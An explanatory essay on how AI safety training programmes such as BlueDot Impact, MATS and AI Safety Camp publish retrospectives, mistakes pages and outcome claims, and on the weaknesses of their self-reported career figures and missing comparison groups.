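# How AI safety training programmes report their own mistakes, and whether outsiders should evaluate them instead

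## What programmes publish about themselves, and why

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Field-building programmes aim to bring more capable people into that work through courses, fellowships, camps and student groups. The better-known ones include BlueDot Impact's online courses, the MATS research fellowship and AI Safety Camp. Many programmes publish accounts of how a round went, what the staff got wrong and what became of the participants. The people who run the programmes write most of these accounts. They know the work best, but they also need applicants and money, so readers may reasonably ask how far they can rely on the accounts and whether outsiders should evaluate the programmes instead.

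### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot is a good programme to start with because it is large and writes a lot about itself. It began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. A reading group is a poor way into a field because the regulars have different gaps in their knowledge and newcomers without the background tend to leave. In 2021 the Cambridge organisers moved to a structured seminar programme, with a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and small weekly discussions, each led by a facilitator. That year's summer round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, and ran for seven weeks with an optional project afterwards. In August 2022 the team set up a separate non-profit, BlueDot Impact, so that they could work only on the courses, according to its founding announcement.

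Students still do readings and exercises on their own, then meet in a small group with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact's report on 2023 described courses of about five hours a week over two to three months, a schedule meant to suit people with demanding jobs. By November 2026, a course took 25 to 40 hours in total, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most students start with a course on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking) and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. The courses are free. BlueDot also runs in-person programmes and gives grants to people who want to change careers.

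BlueDot Impact has grown quickly. Its undated post *Startup studio* describes a team of five that had raised $34 million since 2022. In late 2026 the organisation said it had 20 people, had raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants, and planned to reach 50 staff within a year. A large part of the money came from a single grant. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists $25,649,888 over three years for general support, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). This is almost certainly the $25 million that the timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* puts in 2025.

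The student numbers are harder to establish. On the same timeline, BlueDot Impact gives 400 participants for its first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. Yet in the report on 2023, it counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, well above the 1,300 that the first two timeline figures add up to. The timeline may omit later courses in 2022, or the report may have come out late enough to include some of 2024. "Trained" and "graduated" may also mean different things, and BlueDot defines neither. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, but a head count is about the easiest thing for a course to measure, and an outsider cannot reconcile the two that BlueDot has published.

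### Retrospectives, outcome reports and mistakes pages

Programmes put out three sorts of document about themselves, and it helps to keep them apart because they fail in different ways.

A retrospective is a review by a programme's own staff of how a round or project went. If the project failed or closed, people usually call it a post-mortem. Retrospectives cover how staff ran the programme, including admissions, scheduling, dropouts and discussions that failed to engage participants. BlueDot's staff have written several retrospectives on their courses.

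An outcome report is about a programme's participants and consists mainly of outcome claims, which are statements about what people went on to do, such as the share now working in AI safety. BlueDot Impact's report on 2023 is an outcome report, though its evidence is thin. BlueDot admitted that at the start of that year it did not track attendance and had no idea whether students were doing the readings. By the end of the year it had built software that recorded both. As evidence of the effect on students' lives and careers, it offered three testimonials, all positive.

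The third sort is a standing page of mistakes that an organisation adds to over the years. The practice came to this field from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. It goes back to GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate. GiveWell had such a page by July 2010, the date of one of its early updates. The worst entry concerns December 2007, when GiveWell's staff promoted it in blog comments without properly disclosing who they were, and in some cases deliberately hid their identities. GiveWell apologised publicly, told all its donors, and published the penalties its board imposed and the audio of the board meeting.

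Other organisations took up the idea. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours lists mistakes going back to a review of June to November 2012, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, has a long page covering 2015 onwards. Giving What We Can explains why it publishes *Our mistakes* in nearly the same words the Centre uses for its page. Sentience Institute credits GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators with inspiring its own page.

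These pages can be surprisingly frank, but they are also selective, and the better ones describe what they leave out. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns that its *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, may miss errors from the early years, before current staff arrived. The page mostly covers mistakes that hurt outsiders, such as donors and group organisers, rather than the Centre's own employees. It does not list every inefficiency in the Centre's projects, and it covers Giving What We Can and EA Funds, which later became independent, only from 2016 to 2020. The Centre advises readers to look at its work as well as its own account of it.

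The Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledges that it promised several times to publish an assessment of how its EA Grants programme had performed, and never did. It also says that when it closed projects between 2016 and 2020, it often lacked the staff time for a detailed public evaluation, although these were the projects that most needed one.

GiveWell's omissions are easier to see because it keeps old versions of the page online. The current version, updated in November 2025, concentrates on preventable errors that might make a donor reconsider, and leaves out missteps that mainly hurt productivity or growth. The older list had many of those, including three that have since been removed: hiring too early in 2008, spending too long on policies and procedures in 2009, and spending months in 2011 researching charities that were never likely to earn a top rating. Removing them makes sense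 for a page aimed at donors, but someone starting a similar organisation would probably learn more from the deleted entries than from the ones that stayed.

The most instructive entry for training programmes is in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. The charity used to count "plan changes", cases where its advice had changed someone's career, and its 2018 review described some of the biggest. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then contacted some of the people involved and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several said it had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours rechecked its records, five of the cases in its top category no longer qualified, and it called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It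 has not updated the page since early 2023. It now reflects on its mistakes internally and points readers to its organisational reviews.

### The case for working in public, and the case against

In 2024 BlueDot Impact announced that it would try publishing more of its internal material, and gave several reasons. Applicants, students and partner organisations could find out how it operates without having to email, which matters most for newcomers who don't feel entitled to ask. Staff would spend less time answering questions. Other people could run local versions of the courses or learn from BlueDot's experience, and the fields it teaches would benefit from seeing where the literature has gaps. Publishing would also promote its course brands as "insightful authorities" and BlueDot itself as a good place to work.

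Groups do copy other programmes' courses. BlueDot Impact estimated in its report on 2023 that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, for example, takes 10 to 12 people through BlueDot's material on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026.

The last part of the list is promotion, and BlueDot is open about that. But promotion and learning call for different content. An organiser in Montréal would like to read about the discussion group that fell apart in week three and why, while a post meant to attract applicants and staff works better if it omits the problem or presents it as small and already fixed. BlueDot promised to state its confidence clearly and to publish only what others could use. But the first batch consisted of session plans, guidance and training for facilitators, software code and database standards, which are all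 useful but could not embarrass anyone. The list of reasons also doesn't include letting outsiders check whether the courses work.

There is also a case for publishing less. An organisation may explain its decisions in public for years, hoping a stranger will notice what it missed, and find that this hardly ever happens. The criticism that changes minds comes mostly from a few people who know the subject, follow the work closely and already talk to the staff, so a private draft would have reached them. Public writing also puts at risk the good reputation that helps an organisation hire, keep staff and get access to experts, since some readers quote in bad faith and many more never revise a wrong first impression. A careless post can even spoil relations with the people whose criticism is worth having. Avoiding these problems takes time, because colleagues have to read drafts, and so should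 anyone the post discusses.

The mistakes pages partly support this. It took a professional researcher with the access and patience to question the people concerned to discover that 80,000 Hours was overclaiming. GiveWell itself found an error in the impact estimates in *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, its report on how some past grants had turned out, twelve days after publishing it. But when GiveWell wrongly told Australians that donations to its top charity were tax-deductible, an Australian donor wrote in to correct it. Strangers seem to be good at catching factual errors that affect them personally, but they are much less likely to catch a bad estimate of impact because they rarely have the data.

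Even so, the argument for publishing less doesn't affect most of BlueDot's reasons for publishing, because few of them depend on getting criticism back. The argument is also weak because an organisation can get more of what it needs to know in private as it grows, so it benefits less from publishing even though it has more to teach everyone else. Its staff will feel the drawbacks of publishing and see little of the benefit. Publishing less could also mean fewer well-informed critics, since many of them learned the subject by reading what organisations chose to publish.

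### What a career figure leaves out

The 80,000 Hours episode focused on the counterfactual, which can matter a lot. For a training programme, this means what would have happened to the same people, or the same jobs, without the programme.

Suppose a course has 100 graduates. A year later the organisers survey them all and 40 reply, a response rate of 40%. Of those 40, 20 say they work in AI safety, so the organisers could truthfully announce that half of the graduates who responded now work in the field. But the true figure for all graduates could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 60 who didn't reply works in AI safety, to 80%, if all of them do. People with good news are probably keener to reply, so the true figure is more likely to be near the lower end. If the organisers looked up the other 60 and found 10 more working in the field, the figure would be 30%.

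Some of those 30 would have ended up working in AI safety anyway. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the course, so the organisers need a comparison group of similar people who did not take it. Suppose another 100 applicants were just as promising but the course had no room for them, and a year later 18 of them work in AI safety. The best estimate of the course's effect is then 30 minus 18, or 12 people per hundred, compared with the headline figure of 50.

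Even the figure of 12 assumes that the two groups are alike. If the organisers gave places to the keenest applicants, more than 18 of the graduates would have found jobs without the programme, and the real effect is below 12. And if an employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, the programme has helped the graduate's career but done little for AI safety.

### Who reads a retrospective

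A programme's staff are the first readers of what it writes about itself. They need blunt detail, including which facilitator was bad and which decision was foolish, but they do not need it to be public. Writing for publication can still help them. GiveWell reports that formally writing up its research and asking for feedback has sometimes changed its conclusions.

Organisers elsewhere need mundane details, such as how many people dropped out and when, how many hours each part took, and what the staff tried and abandoned. Reports of failures are more useful to them than reports of successes, and a general statement that the course went well doesn't help them.

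Applicants need results for people like themselves to judge whether the course is worth their 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot claims on its home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months. A mid-career civil servant and a machine learning student can't both use that overall figure to estimate their own chances.

Funders need the 12 from the invented example and what it cost, which a retrospective about scheduling and discussion quality does not provide. They may also have less time than before to work out these figures themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. To manage this, it has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person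 besides the investigator. With shorter investigations, decisions are likely to rest more on figures the programmes supply.

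## Retrospectives on how programmes were run

BlueDot's most detailed retrospectives cover two consecutive rounds of its AI alignment course, starting in March and June 2024. The course teaches ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Participants met weekly in discussion groups, which BlueDot calls cohorts, and then spent several weeks on a project of their own. Adam Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot, reviewed both rounds, so readers can check whether a mistake he admitted in July still affected participants in the autumn.

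### What BlueDot learned from the March round

For *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) had attendance records, 8,400 ratings of readings and videos, an end-of-course survey, interviews with participants and recordings of some discussions. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5. BlueDot sent the survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out, which is better than asking only those who finished. But Jones reported the results as shares of responses (63% praised the readings and exercises, 16% complained about the course website) without a response rate, so outsiders can't tell how many dropouts answered. The ratings have a similar problem, because someone who gives up halfway through a paper may never rate it.

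The data were more useful where they contradicted the staff's judgement. BlueDot put a lot of work into scoring every application consistently. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compared the scores with what participants then did. Of the participants with the top score, 14% produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Facilitators did single out top scorers as promising about twice as often (11% compared with 5%), so the scores had some value. Jones also looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected and concluded that it probably should have accepted them.

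The paid advertising went worse. Jones had hoped to learn where BlueDot should spend its money, but the tracking was poor and the LinkedIn adverts brought in too few people to analyse, none of them strong participants by his criteria. For the next round, BlueDot tried five platforms and kept better records. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that each accepted application cost about £228 on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter. Reddit cost £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants.

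Most of the other admissions were about logistics. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that a bug in a new automation sent some participants emails wrongly saying they were no longer on the course. The first opening event had too much in it and had technical problems. The course website lost people's answers to exercises. BlueDot also reshuffled the cohorts before the project phase, which split up people who had got to know each other. Attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion session to 54% at the first project session.

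### Whether the June round went better

BlueDot acted on much of this. In June it kept cohorts together for the project phase, gave out templates for proposals and write-ups, published examples of good projects and had participants set weekly goals. Jones compared the two rounds:

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submissions with a high-quality rating | 42% | 56% |
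| Participants with a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |
| Attendance at session 8 | 71% | 67% |

The third row is the product of the first two (0.36 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15 and 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28). On these figures, the share of participants who finished with a high-quality project almost doubled.

Some of that improvement may come from a change in marking. June was the first round for which BlueDot formally hired judges, using a job advert and a short work test. Before that, staff, facilitators and personal contacts had marked the projects. To count as high-quality in March, a project had to be novel, well communicated, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety, and new judges could easily apply that standard more or less strictly. Half of June's participants submitted a project. If the new judges were more generous and the true share of good submissions stayed at 42%, then 21% of participants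 produced a high-quality project. So about 6 points of the 13-point improvement come from more people submitting, whoever the judges were. The other 7 could be partly or wholly an effect of marking. BlueDot could have found out without much extra work by mixing some March projects in with those it gave the June judges.

The rise in submissions is more reliable, though not perfect. Late projects were still coming in when Jones wrote up the March round. He expected them to add one to three points to the 36%, but he used 36% again in October. June's applicants also filled in a revised form, so the two intakes may have differed. Even so, a rise from perhaps 38% to 50% is large, and BlueDot had designed its changes to increase submissions. BlueDot made all the changes at once, so nobody can say which one mattered.

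The attendance figures don't match those in the earlier review. In July Jones gave 74% for session 7 of the March round, its last discussion session, and 54% for session 8, when projects began. He later gave 71% for March's session 8, which matches neither figure. If he meant to compare the last discussion session of each round, attendance fell by seven points instead of four. He thought the drop might be due to an extra week of material, which is plausible. The three-point difference matters little, and readers can spot it only because BlueDot published so much detail, but it is a reason not to treat the figures in a retrospective as audited.

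### The feedback experiment

BlueDot Impact ran a randomised test of one part of the project phase. Its central team had time to comment on only about half of the June project proposals, so it picked that half at random. Forty-one proposals got comments and 40 didn't, although all participants had feedback from their cohort and facilitator. The projects with comments did slightly worse. Participants submitted 78% of them, against 85% of the others, and 49% earned a high-quality rating, against 60%. Projects with comments scored a little higher for communication and a little lower for research quality. None of the differences was statistically significant.

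BlueDot concluded that it should either drop the comments or change them substantially. But the groups were so small that the test could have missed a worthwhile benefit. BlueDot describes the 49% and 60% as shares of submitted projects, but they fit 20 out of 41 and 24 out of 40, which are shares of all the proposals. Using those counts, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of comments runs from a 33-point drop in the share of high-quality projects to a 10-point rise. The decision still makes sense given how much staff time the comments took. But the result doesn't establish that feedback is useless to beginners, and BlueDot said it hadn't checked any of its explanations, such as that beginners struggle more with execution than with ideas.

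The experiment also bears on the practices BlueDot didn't test. The staff had expected their comments to help at least a little, and their confidence in the templates, the weekly goals and the unbroken cohorts rested on the same sort of judgement.

### Mistakes in the June round

Attendance dropped unevenly in June, so BlueDot had to disband some cohorts and move people around. In one case it gave the cohort and its facilitator little warning and no option to carry on. Jones said this was probably a mistake. He said BlueDot should manage attendance better but gave no specific remedy. Several people struggled to find the project deadline, and BlueDot then put it on the main course page. Answers to exercises kept disappearing, as they had in March, but by October Jones believed BlueDot had fixed this.

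The most serious admission was about session 2, which introduces AI alignment. Some facilitators thought the course didn't make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed that session. Participants mostly remembered the techniques the course taught, but often didn't understand how much was at stake or which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. BlueDot had tried to correct this by steering participants' projects, but that wasn't enough, and it planned to rewrite the session for October.

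### Three smaller projects

Reviews of smaller projects tend to be one person's account. The *Moonshot Alignment Program* was planned as five weeks of teamwork from August 2025 on what its announcement called "the hard part of alignment", getting values into AI models. It attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs, but it started two weeks late and only about 15 people took part. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser blames mostly fixable mistakes. The announcement had guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which covered everyone who applied, and only the organiser had the knowledge, communication skills and free time to give it. A teammate's custom software for reviewing applications then used up several days, and the research guides were much harder to write than expected. Next time the organiser plans to promise feedback to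 50 people, review applications by hand and allow at least three months to prepare.

A former head of Oxford's AI safety student group was more self-critical. The group had tried to serve philosophers, economists and engineers together and had put much of its effort into talks, although its keenest members were happy with socials alone. The organiser had largely inherited this plan from the previous year without questioning it. They had taken the job because nobody else seemed willing, and had found it hard to tell the rest of the team how draining it was. The other organisers did not check the account before it went online and might remember the year differently.

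The AI Safety Field Building Hub, which tried to interest machine learning researchers in safety, closed after about six months as its grant from the FTX Future Fund ran out. Its founder acknowledged that it had not met two of its stated aims, which were to take on projects that the community suggested and to mentor people new to field-building. The founder hadn't done an impact assessment but reported some figures, including poor ones. In one pilot, 28 researchers worked through safety readings and answered questions about them. Eight seemed interested afterwards and two seemed annoyed, and the founder thought this result wasn't good enough to build on.

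The Hub's founder also described the work that would follow if new funding came through, and invited donors to get in touch. This doesn't make the admissions false, but someone seeking funding has a reason to treat a failed aim as an argument for a narrower organisation next time, rather than ask whether the work deserves funding at all.

### Operational mistakes and mistakes of purpose

Most of the mistakes in these accounts are operational, including the wrong emails, the disbanded cohort, the missing deadline, the poor adverts and the promise of feedback that one person had to keep. Far fewer raise doubts about the programme's purpose.

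BlueDot's reviews include doubts about the course as well as the failure of session 2. Jones wondered whether an alignment course was the right place to teach critical thinking, writing and research taste (the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones). Hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers to AI safety lacked these skills. BlueDot considered admitting only people who already had them, but few applicants would have qualified. Jones also reported, without answering it, one facilitator's more basic criticism that the techniques on the course don't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

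The Oxford organiser came closest to saying that a programme had been doing the wrong things, but by then no longer had a programme to defend. The Moonshot organiser, who plans to try again, never asked whether small teams working part-time for five weeks could make progress on a problem that full-time researchers hadn't solved.

An innocent explanation for the imbalance is that ratings and attendance figures arrive every week, while it can take years to find out whether graduates do anything useful. Jones said his June review was meant to improve the course, and that he wasn't trying to quantify its impact. A less innocent explanation is that a bug or a missing deadline is easy to admit, especially once someone has fixed it. Both are probably true, and a reader has no good way to tell how much each contributes.

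### Choosing what to confess

The main complaint about retrospectives is that insiders choose which mistakes to admit. Defenders can reply that only insiders know enough to do this, which is true for some of the material. Only BlueDot could have compared its admissions scores with people's later projects, and only the Moonshot organiser's team knew why the programme was late. The reply is weaker for the lost exercise answers and the missing deadline, which participants experienced and complained about. Outsiders can also check some of what insiders admit. For instance, anyone could read the promise to the first 300 applicants in the Moonshot announcement.

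Omissions are harder to check and tend to come out only when participants or applicants speak up. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a training programme called the Pareto Fellowship, promised a detailed review of it and never published one. Applicants complained on a public forum in 2018 about how staff had interviewed them, but the Centre didn't add this to its mistakes page until 2020.

The Centre's grant programmes are a better test of what happens without reviews. EA Ventures, which began in February 2015, invited people to submit projects and offered to introduce the good ones to funders. It received about 100 applications, moved about $100,000 in funding and closed in 2016 without a public announcement. People repeatedly asked for a post-mortem, but none appeared. One of its founders later blamed a shortage of exciting projects and a lack of interest from funders, but had said in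 mid-2015 that the applications were better and more numerous than expected. At a conference in 2017, the founder drew another lesson, that anyone giving away money should have it in the bank first.

The Centre then started EA Grants in 2017 and a programme of grants for local group organisers in 2018. Like EA Ventures, both had too few staff, gave out far less than planned and left applicants uncertain. For 2019 the Centre announced a combined budget of $3.7 million for the two but gave out about $1.1 million. It repeatedly missed its own dates for opening applications. Neither programme got the public evaluation that the Centre had promised.

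A post-mortem on EA Ventures might have prevented some of this, since the need for enough staff before inviting applications is an easy lesson to draw. But the Centre had five chief executives between 2016 and 2019 and was often short of staff, which could explain both the missing reviews and the repeated failures. The programmes became less troubled under stable management after 2019, even though public evaluations stayed rare, so publishing wasn't essential to improvement. Nor did it guarantee improvement at BlueDot, where Jones wrote up the problem of lost exercise answers in July and participants still had it in the next round. The Centre's silence probably hurt outsiders most, because they went on making plans around grants that weren't available.

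### Whether the reviews continued, and who used them

BlueDot Impact wrote the March reviews mainly for its own staff, but hoped that people running local versions of its courses would also learn from its mistakes. It was still publishing such material regularly in autumn 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts* lists a September post about a persistent software bug and an October post about the feedback experiment.

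By autumn 2025 at least some of BlueDot Impact's reviews were shorter and looser. That year seven people came to its office for what they thought was a five-day course, but on the first day the staff decided to run something closer to an incubator for new organisations. BlueDot admitted that this caused "some whiplash". The staff wanted to find at least one pair of co-founders, but by the end of that day it was clear to them that none of the seven would start something together. BlueDot promised better screening and a proper pitch day next time. A month later it announced that it had given £50,000 to a start-up from the group.

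BlueDot Impact seems to have stopped publishing reviews of its course rounds in 2026. No title in its *Sitemap* (2026), or among its posts from then until mid-November, is that of a retrospective on a course round. The closest are accounts of two one-off events, a weekend hackathon and *Context Week*, a four-day residential experiment with 24 participants. In April, BlueDot Impact reported on 77 small grants worth over $50,000 in total. It said the programme had worked and described six of the best grants, without mentioning any that had failed.

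The change may have mundane causes. BlueDot's main courses now run every month, so a full review of each round would be a lot of work. Jones wrote all the 2024 course reviews discussed here, and his name isn't on any post from late April to mid-November 2026. BlueDot may well still review its courses internally. But its public reviews became scarcer as it took on far more money and students, which gave outsiders more to check.

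There is little evidence that other organisers learned much from the reviews. The closest is Jones's report that several people who had taken the course asked to use BlueDot's scheduling tools and that BlueDot released the code, but wanting the software isn't the same as learning from the mistakes. The Moonshot post-mortem, *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, did draw some useful advice. One reader pointed out that the organiser could have started on time and sent rejected applicants their feedback a month after the programme ended, or not at all, which is arguably a better fix than any on the organiser's own list.

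## How programmes measure their own results

A funder can learn from a retrospective whether more people turned up or finished a project, but not whether anyone's career changed. BlueDot and MATS have both tried to measure career changes, BlueDot by looking people up and MATS mostly by asking them. The two methods are prone to different errors.

### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers an early round of the alignment course, which had 450 applications and 342 offers. For a baseline, staff went back to the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans. They judged that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. They then searched everyone's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent a survey in January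 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gave that as 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The staff sorted the 105 extra people by their applications. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea how, and BlueDot believes the course got them there sooner and made them better at it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. After reading survey answers and comparing the old plans with what these people had done since, the staff concluded that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but the end of the write-up counts all 20.

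The search was a good idea because it kept people who ignored the survey in the count. BlueDot also calculated its percentages from everyone who received an offer, including any who dropped out or never came, so the result is probably lower than a figure for graduates alone would be.

The classification is less reliable. Staff had to use a lot of judgement to decide what counted as "signs of work motivated by AI safety", they presumably hoped for a high number, and BlueDot describes no second check by anyone else. The staff also measured involvement with a form before the course but with a web search and a survey afterwards, so someone who did the same amount of safety work at both dates could have been counted only the second time. The published numbers imply that all 18 people who started in the field were still in it two years later, which is possible but a little surprising.

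### What one career change cost

BlueDot put the cost at £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342. What a funder got for that money depends on whom they count:

| Who counts as a result | People | Cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone working in AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| Those who entered after applying | 105 | £1,430 |
| Those redirected, if all 20 count | 20 | £7,520 |
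| Those redirected, if "most" means 15 | 15 | £10,030 |
| Those redirected, if "most" means 11 | 11 | £13,680 |

The same course looks six times as expensive on the third line as on the first, so two programmes' costs per outcome can be compared only if both define the outcome the same way. Even the highest figure is probably well below a year's pay for one researcher, so the course was good value if BlueDot is right about the 20.

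The estimate that the course redirected 20 people is the weakest number in the study, because it depends on staff judgement and on what former students told the people who had run their course. If closer questioning showed that the course had redirected only 10 people, the cost would be about £15,000 per person.

### Why careers might have changed anyway

Between the two counts, the share of the cohort working in AI safety rose by 31 percentage points, though BlueDot doesn't claim that the course caused the whole increase. If a fifth of similar people would have entered the field without the course, its effect would be 11 points, or about 37 people, at a cost of roughly £4,100 each.

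A fifth is plausible. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two counts, and advanced AI went from a niche interest to a regular news story. Stephen McAleese estimates that the AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time-equivalent workers to about 1,100 by 2025. Someone who wanted to work in AI safety in early 2022 probably had far more openings two years later, whether or not they had taken a course.

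Most of those who took the course had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety. One of the two organisers of the 2022 round later wrote that students come because the topic already interests them, and that "you'll never know the counterfactual" for what they go on to do.

BlueDot could have compared the course's participants with the 108 applicants who received no offer. The organisers had these applicants' CVs and career plans, and BlueDot's staff could have searched for them online as they did for participants. The comparison would have overstated the course's effect, since the organisers presumably turned down the weaker applicants, but it would have given a rough upper limit on that effect for a few days' extra work.

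### The MATS alumni survey

MATS is more selective than a BlueDot course and matches its fellows with experienced researchers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It got 72 replies (a 46% response rate).

Two separate results were 78%. One is the share of respondents who were currently doing this kind of work, made up of 49% who were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways to keep AI safe even if its aims are wrong) and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. Depending on what the non-respondents were doing, the share of all alumni in this kind of work could have been from 36% to 90%.

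The other 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining these answers favours MATS, because someone who thought they had an 80% chance of publishing anyway could honestly choose "possibly". The 78% can hardly refer to all 72 respondents, since only 68% had published any alignment research. If it refers only to those who had published, about 38 people gave one of these answers, which is 53% of respondents and about a quarter of all alumni. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people publish without a fellowship.

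The reported effects on speed and quality were more modest. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said MATS had made the work much better.

MATS was open about unflattering answers. It asked alumni whether the programme had harmed any of their outcomes and published some of the complaints, including one from a person who found the experience slightly negative overall. One of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two more alumni reported such work in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics, but MATS listed them anyway. Other alumni also replied late, so these two replies are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if people who leave safety work are slower to answer.

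A count of people "working on AI safety" can include people in very different situations. Within five months of an extension programme in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% of the scholars were working on AI safety full-time. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 17% had not found a job. The count doesn't establish that anyone wanted to hire the independent researchers, though their work may be excellent.

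The latest figures come from a survey that 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. This is more candid than most outcome claims, but the analysis has problems. The text puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+", while the table gives 83% to 100% for every cohort. In the same table, 94% of the most recent cohort worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI), so the categories must overlap almost completely or contain an error. MATS also plays down skills as a benefit, although more respondents credited it with improving their skills (32) than with strengthening their CV (30) or providing professional connections (24). In 2026 MATS was working on an updated impact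 analysis.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety training programmes had published about their results, including BlueDot, MATS, AI Safety Camp, the Anthropic Fellows programme and smaller fellowships such as LASR Labs and Talos. The auditor was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. The auditor used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

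| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that published it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The zero on the first line is the most important result. Every programme that mentioned what would have happened without it had relied on participants' own opinions. The auditor proposed following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. Programmes already have most of what they need to do this because, according to the audit, all 17 reject most applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details. The audit covers only public information, so a programme with excellent private data would get the same result as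 one with no data.

The auditor's harshest example was the claim on BlueDot Impact's home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months. BlueDot doesn't define "impactful", say how many graduates it counted or explain how it found out. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, where BlueDot says that it has over 10,000 alumni and that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be a large part of the field. The figures could be consistent if "graduates" are a much smaller group than "alumni", if the 25% comes from one good cohort, or if impactful roles include biosecurity or jobs that BlueDot wouldn't call AI safety. But the reader has to guess, whereas BlueDot's study of the 2022 course at least gave a denominator and a method.

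Other programmes also put their highest figures where readers could least check them. LASR Labs reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gave its figure of 70% only in an appeal for donations, although it did provide the underlying numbers (58 of 83). Neither had published an impact report. MATS and ARENA, a technical training programme, did publish reports, with lower figures and stated limitations.

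The auditor also thought that the programmes with the most money disclosed the least. Only AI Safety Camp, which spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full (Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*). Kairos, which runs several programmes, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

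A MATS staff member objected that MATS has the most money of the group and shares a lot of data, which is a fair counterexample. The staff member also suggested that AI Safety Camp had paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had little reason to. This second point helps explain the pattern, since most programmes that can raise tens of millions of dollars without publishing a comparison group won't spend time on one.

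The auditor drew a less convincing conclusion from the MATS survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people that keen would probably have gone into AI safety anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That may be true, but this answer is poor evidence for it, because someone might also work unpaid if they valued the mentoring enough.

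### What a job count misses

Several people who replied to the audit argued that it took too narrow a view of what programmes do. The MATS staff member said the main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable goal and could be valuable. If BlueDot's course brought each of those 85 people into the field three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work. But BlueDot has not published an estimate of the time saved. A programme could measure it by comparing how long participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place take to find their first job in AI safety.

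Programmes also screen candidates. An employer with little time for recruitment can treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign of quality, which saves effort even if the same person would have got the job anyway. The auditor accepted this point and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have taken to find the same person otherwise.

Programmes can also lead to new organisations, and one successful organisation can matter more than dozens of placements. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder is better placed than most fellows to judge what would have happened without the programme, but this is one person's opinion, and MATS chose which replies to print.

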